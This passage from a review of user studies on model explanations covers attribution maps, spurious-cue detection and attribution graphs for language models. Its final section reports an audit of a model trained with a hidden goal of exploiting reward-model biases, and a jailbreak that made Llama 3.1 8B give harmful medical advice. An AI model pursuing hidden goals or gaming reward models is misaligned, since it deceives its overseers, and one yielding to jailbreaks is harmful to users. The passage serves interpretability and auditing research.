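The map does not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it improves their results with the accurate model and worsens them with the inaccurate one. Something similar may explain a reversal in the dog-breed results. On the test images, which were mostly misclassified, people who saw the nearest training images did worse than those who saw only the confidence score. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how common such cases are in practice, the nearest-image display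 scored highest, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone. On the altered dog photographs, both kinds of explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong answer.

*AttributionLab* (2023) describes how a map that marks the object can mislead in this way. Readers assume that the network recognized the object as they would, although it may have used something else in the same place. Suppose a network mistakes a beagle for a labrador and the map marks the dog's ears. A reader who checks only that the network "looked at the dog" will be reassured, even though the map would look much the same for a correct answer.

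People also like having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Participants were willing to give up a lot of accuracy for displays that did little to improve their judgment.

### Finding a fault that nobody mentioned

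Developers often want explanations to help them catch a model that relies on a *spurious cue*, something that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers rated each model from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it). One model had learned to recognize backgrounds instead of animals, and its attribution maps correctly marked the background.

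The median rating for this model was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 for a sound model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't mark the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels and one whose last layer had random weights, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. Someone who can't recognize a wrong answer couldn't do this, such as a developer without medical training who is checking an X-ray classifier.

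*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study with 200 participants, some of whom knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives median ratings on a similar scale. TCAV scores the model's sensitivity to named concepts, and training-image ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's answer.

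| Shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already suspect the cue. That seems slightly too strong, because even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV both lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But a 3 means undecided, and a company might well release the model anyway. With a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. TCAV can test only the concepts that someone names, so it is best suited to cases where the user already suspects the cue.

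A warning can also cause false alarms. The researchers pasted a text tag into photographs of dogs and compared each model's maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical. Gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a sound model that ignored it, so someone who looked for the tag would have found it marked in both. The researchers told the models apart with the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They added the tag and measured how often a model changed its answer to the class associated with it. They counted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and as sound if less than 10%.

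The maps did worse still when the cue was a blurred background, even for someone who knew about the cue, because a blur has no distinct shape that stands out on a map. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a good score doesn't mean a person would notice the cue.

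These results are compatible with the wolf experiment, in which maps clearly helped people learn that a classifier used the background. People in that experiment had to predict the classifier's answers, while the quality testers had to decide whether a model was fit for use. Someone can learn that a model relies on snow without treating that as a reason to reject it. The wolf experiment also repeated the cue across a short series of images, which makes it easier to spot than a cue that appears in a few images out of thousands.

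### Does showing attribution with activations help?

The fox result is a good reason to combine activations with attribution, since activations could show what the network detected, which an attribution map leaves out. A direct test would use one network and one attribution method, and randomly assign people to see activations, attribution, both or neither. None of the studies described here ran such a test, so the central claim for combined displays still rests on argument and examples.

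Nguyen and colleagues in effect compared a display based on activations with one based on attribution, because they chose the nearest training images by comparing activations alone. The activation display was more effective on ImageNet. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the researchers left combining the two to future work.

The evidence is better for Concept Relevance Propagation, which shows example images beside each channel's attribution map. It beat Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in Achtibat and colleagues' border experiment, which favors a combined display over an ordinary attribution map. But nobody saw the example images without the attribution, and the three methods calculate attribution differently, so it isn't clear which part of the display made the difference.

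ProtoPNet, one of the networks in the *HIVE* study, is built to display activations and contributions together. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and gives each match a similarity score, which is an activation. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products to get the class score, so each product is a contribution. Kim and colleagues showed participants the matching images but, after pilot studies, left out most of the technical details. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that they hid the activation values and separated the matches by class, which isn't how the network works. Participants therefore judged the images without the numbers that would have shown which matches mattered.

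Even so, they accepted fewer of the incorrect bird predictions than people who saw Grad-CAM (53.6% against 67.2%). They were worse at picking the right class from four when the network was correct (54.5% against 71.2%), and the study took them about twice as long. Their ratings of how similar the matched parts looked had no significant relationship with the network's scores. Any display that explains an activation with a picture has this problem, because the reader may see a different resemblance from the one the network measured. In the earlier experiments on feature visualization, pictures also gave people little help in predicting what causes a unit to activate.

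Colin and colleagues also mention a study that used artificial images whose relevant features were known. In it, people who saw concept-based explanations did no better at identifying those features than people who saw no explanations.

### Reading an attribution graph

For language models, the evidence comes mostly from the people who built the tools. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, they say, a trained reader can find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, excluding follow-up experiments. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours on average.

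A newcomer would need longer, because the complex interface takes time to learn. Lindsey and colleagues believe that the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this answer subjective and note that they didn't register their predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison. "Satisfying" is also their own judgment and doesn't measure faithfulness.

In one case that resembles an audit, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They expected features for these biases to be active only where a bias was relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. An auditor could use such a pattern as a warning sign. However, the researchers caution that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so an audit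 that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Automation could make such searches much faster. Arora and colleagues report that their automatic pipeline found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. But neither project compared auditors who had a graph with auditors who could only question the model, so it is unclear how much the graph helps.
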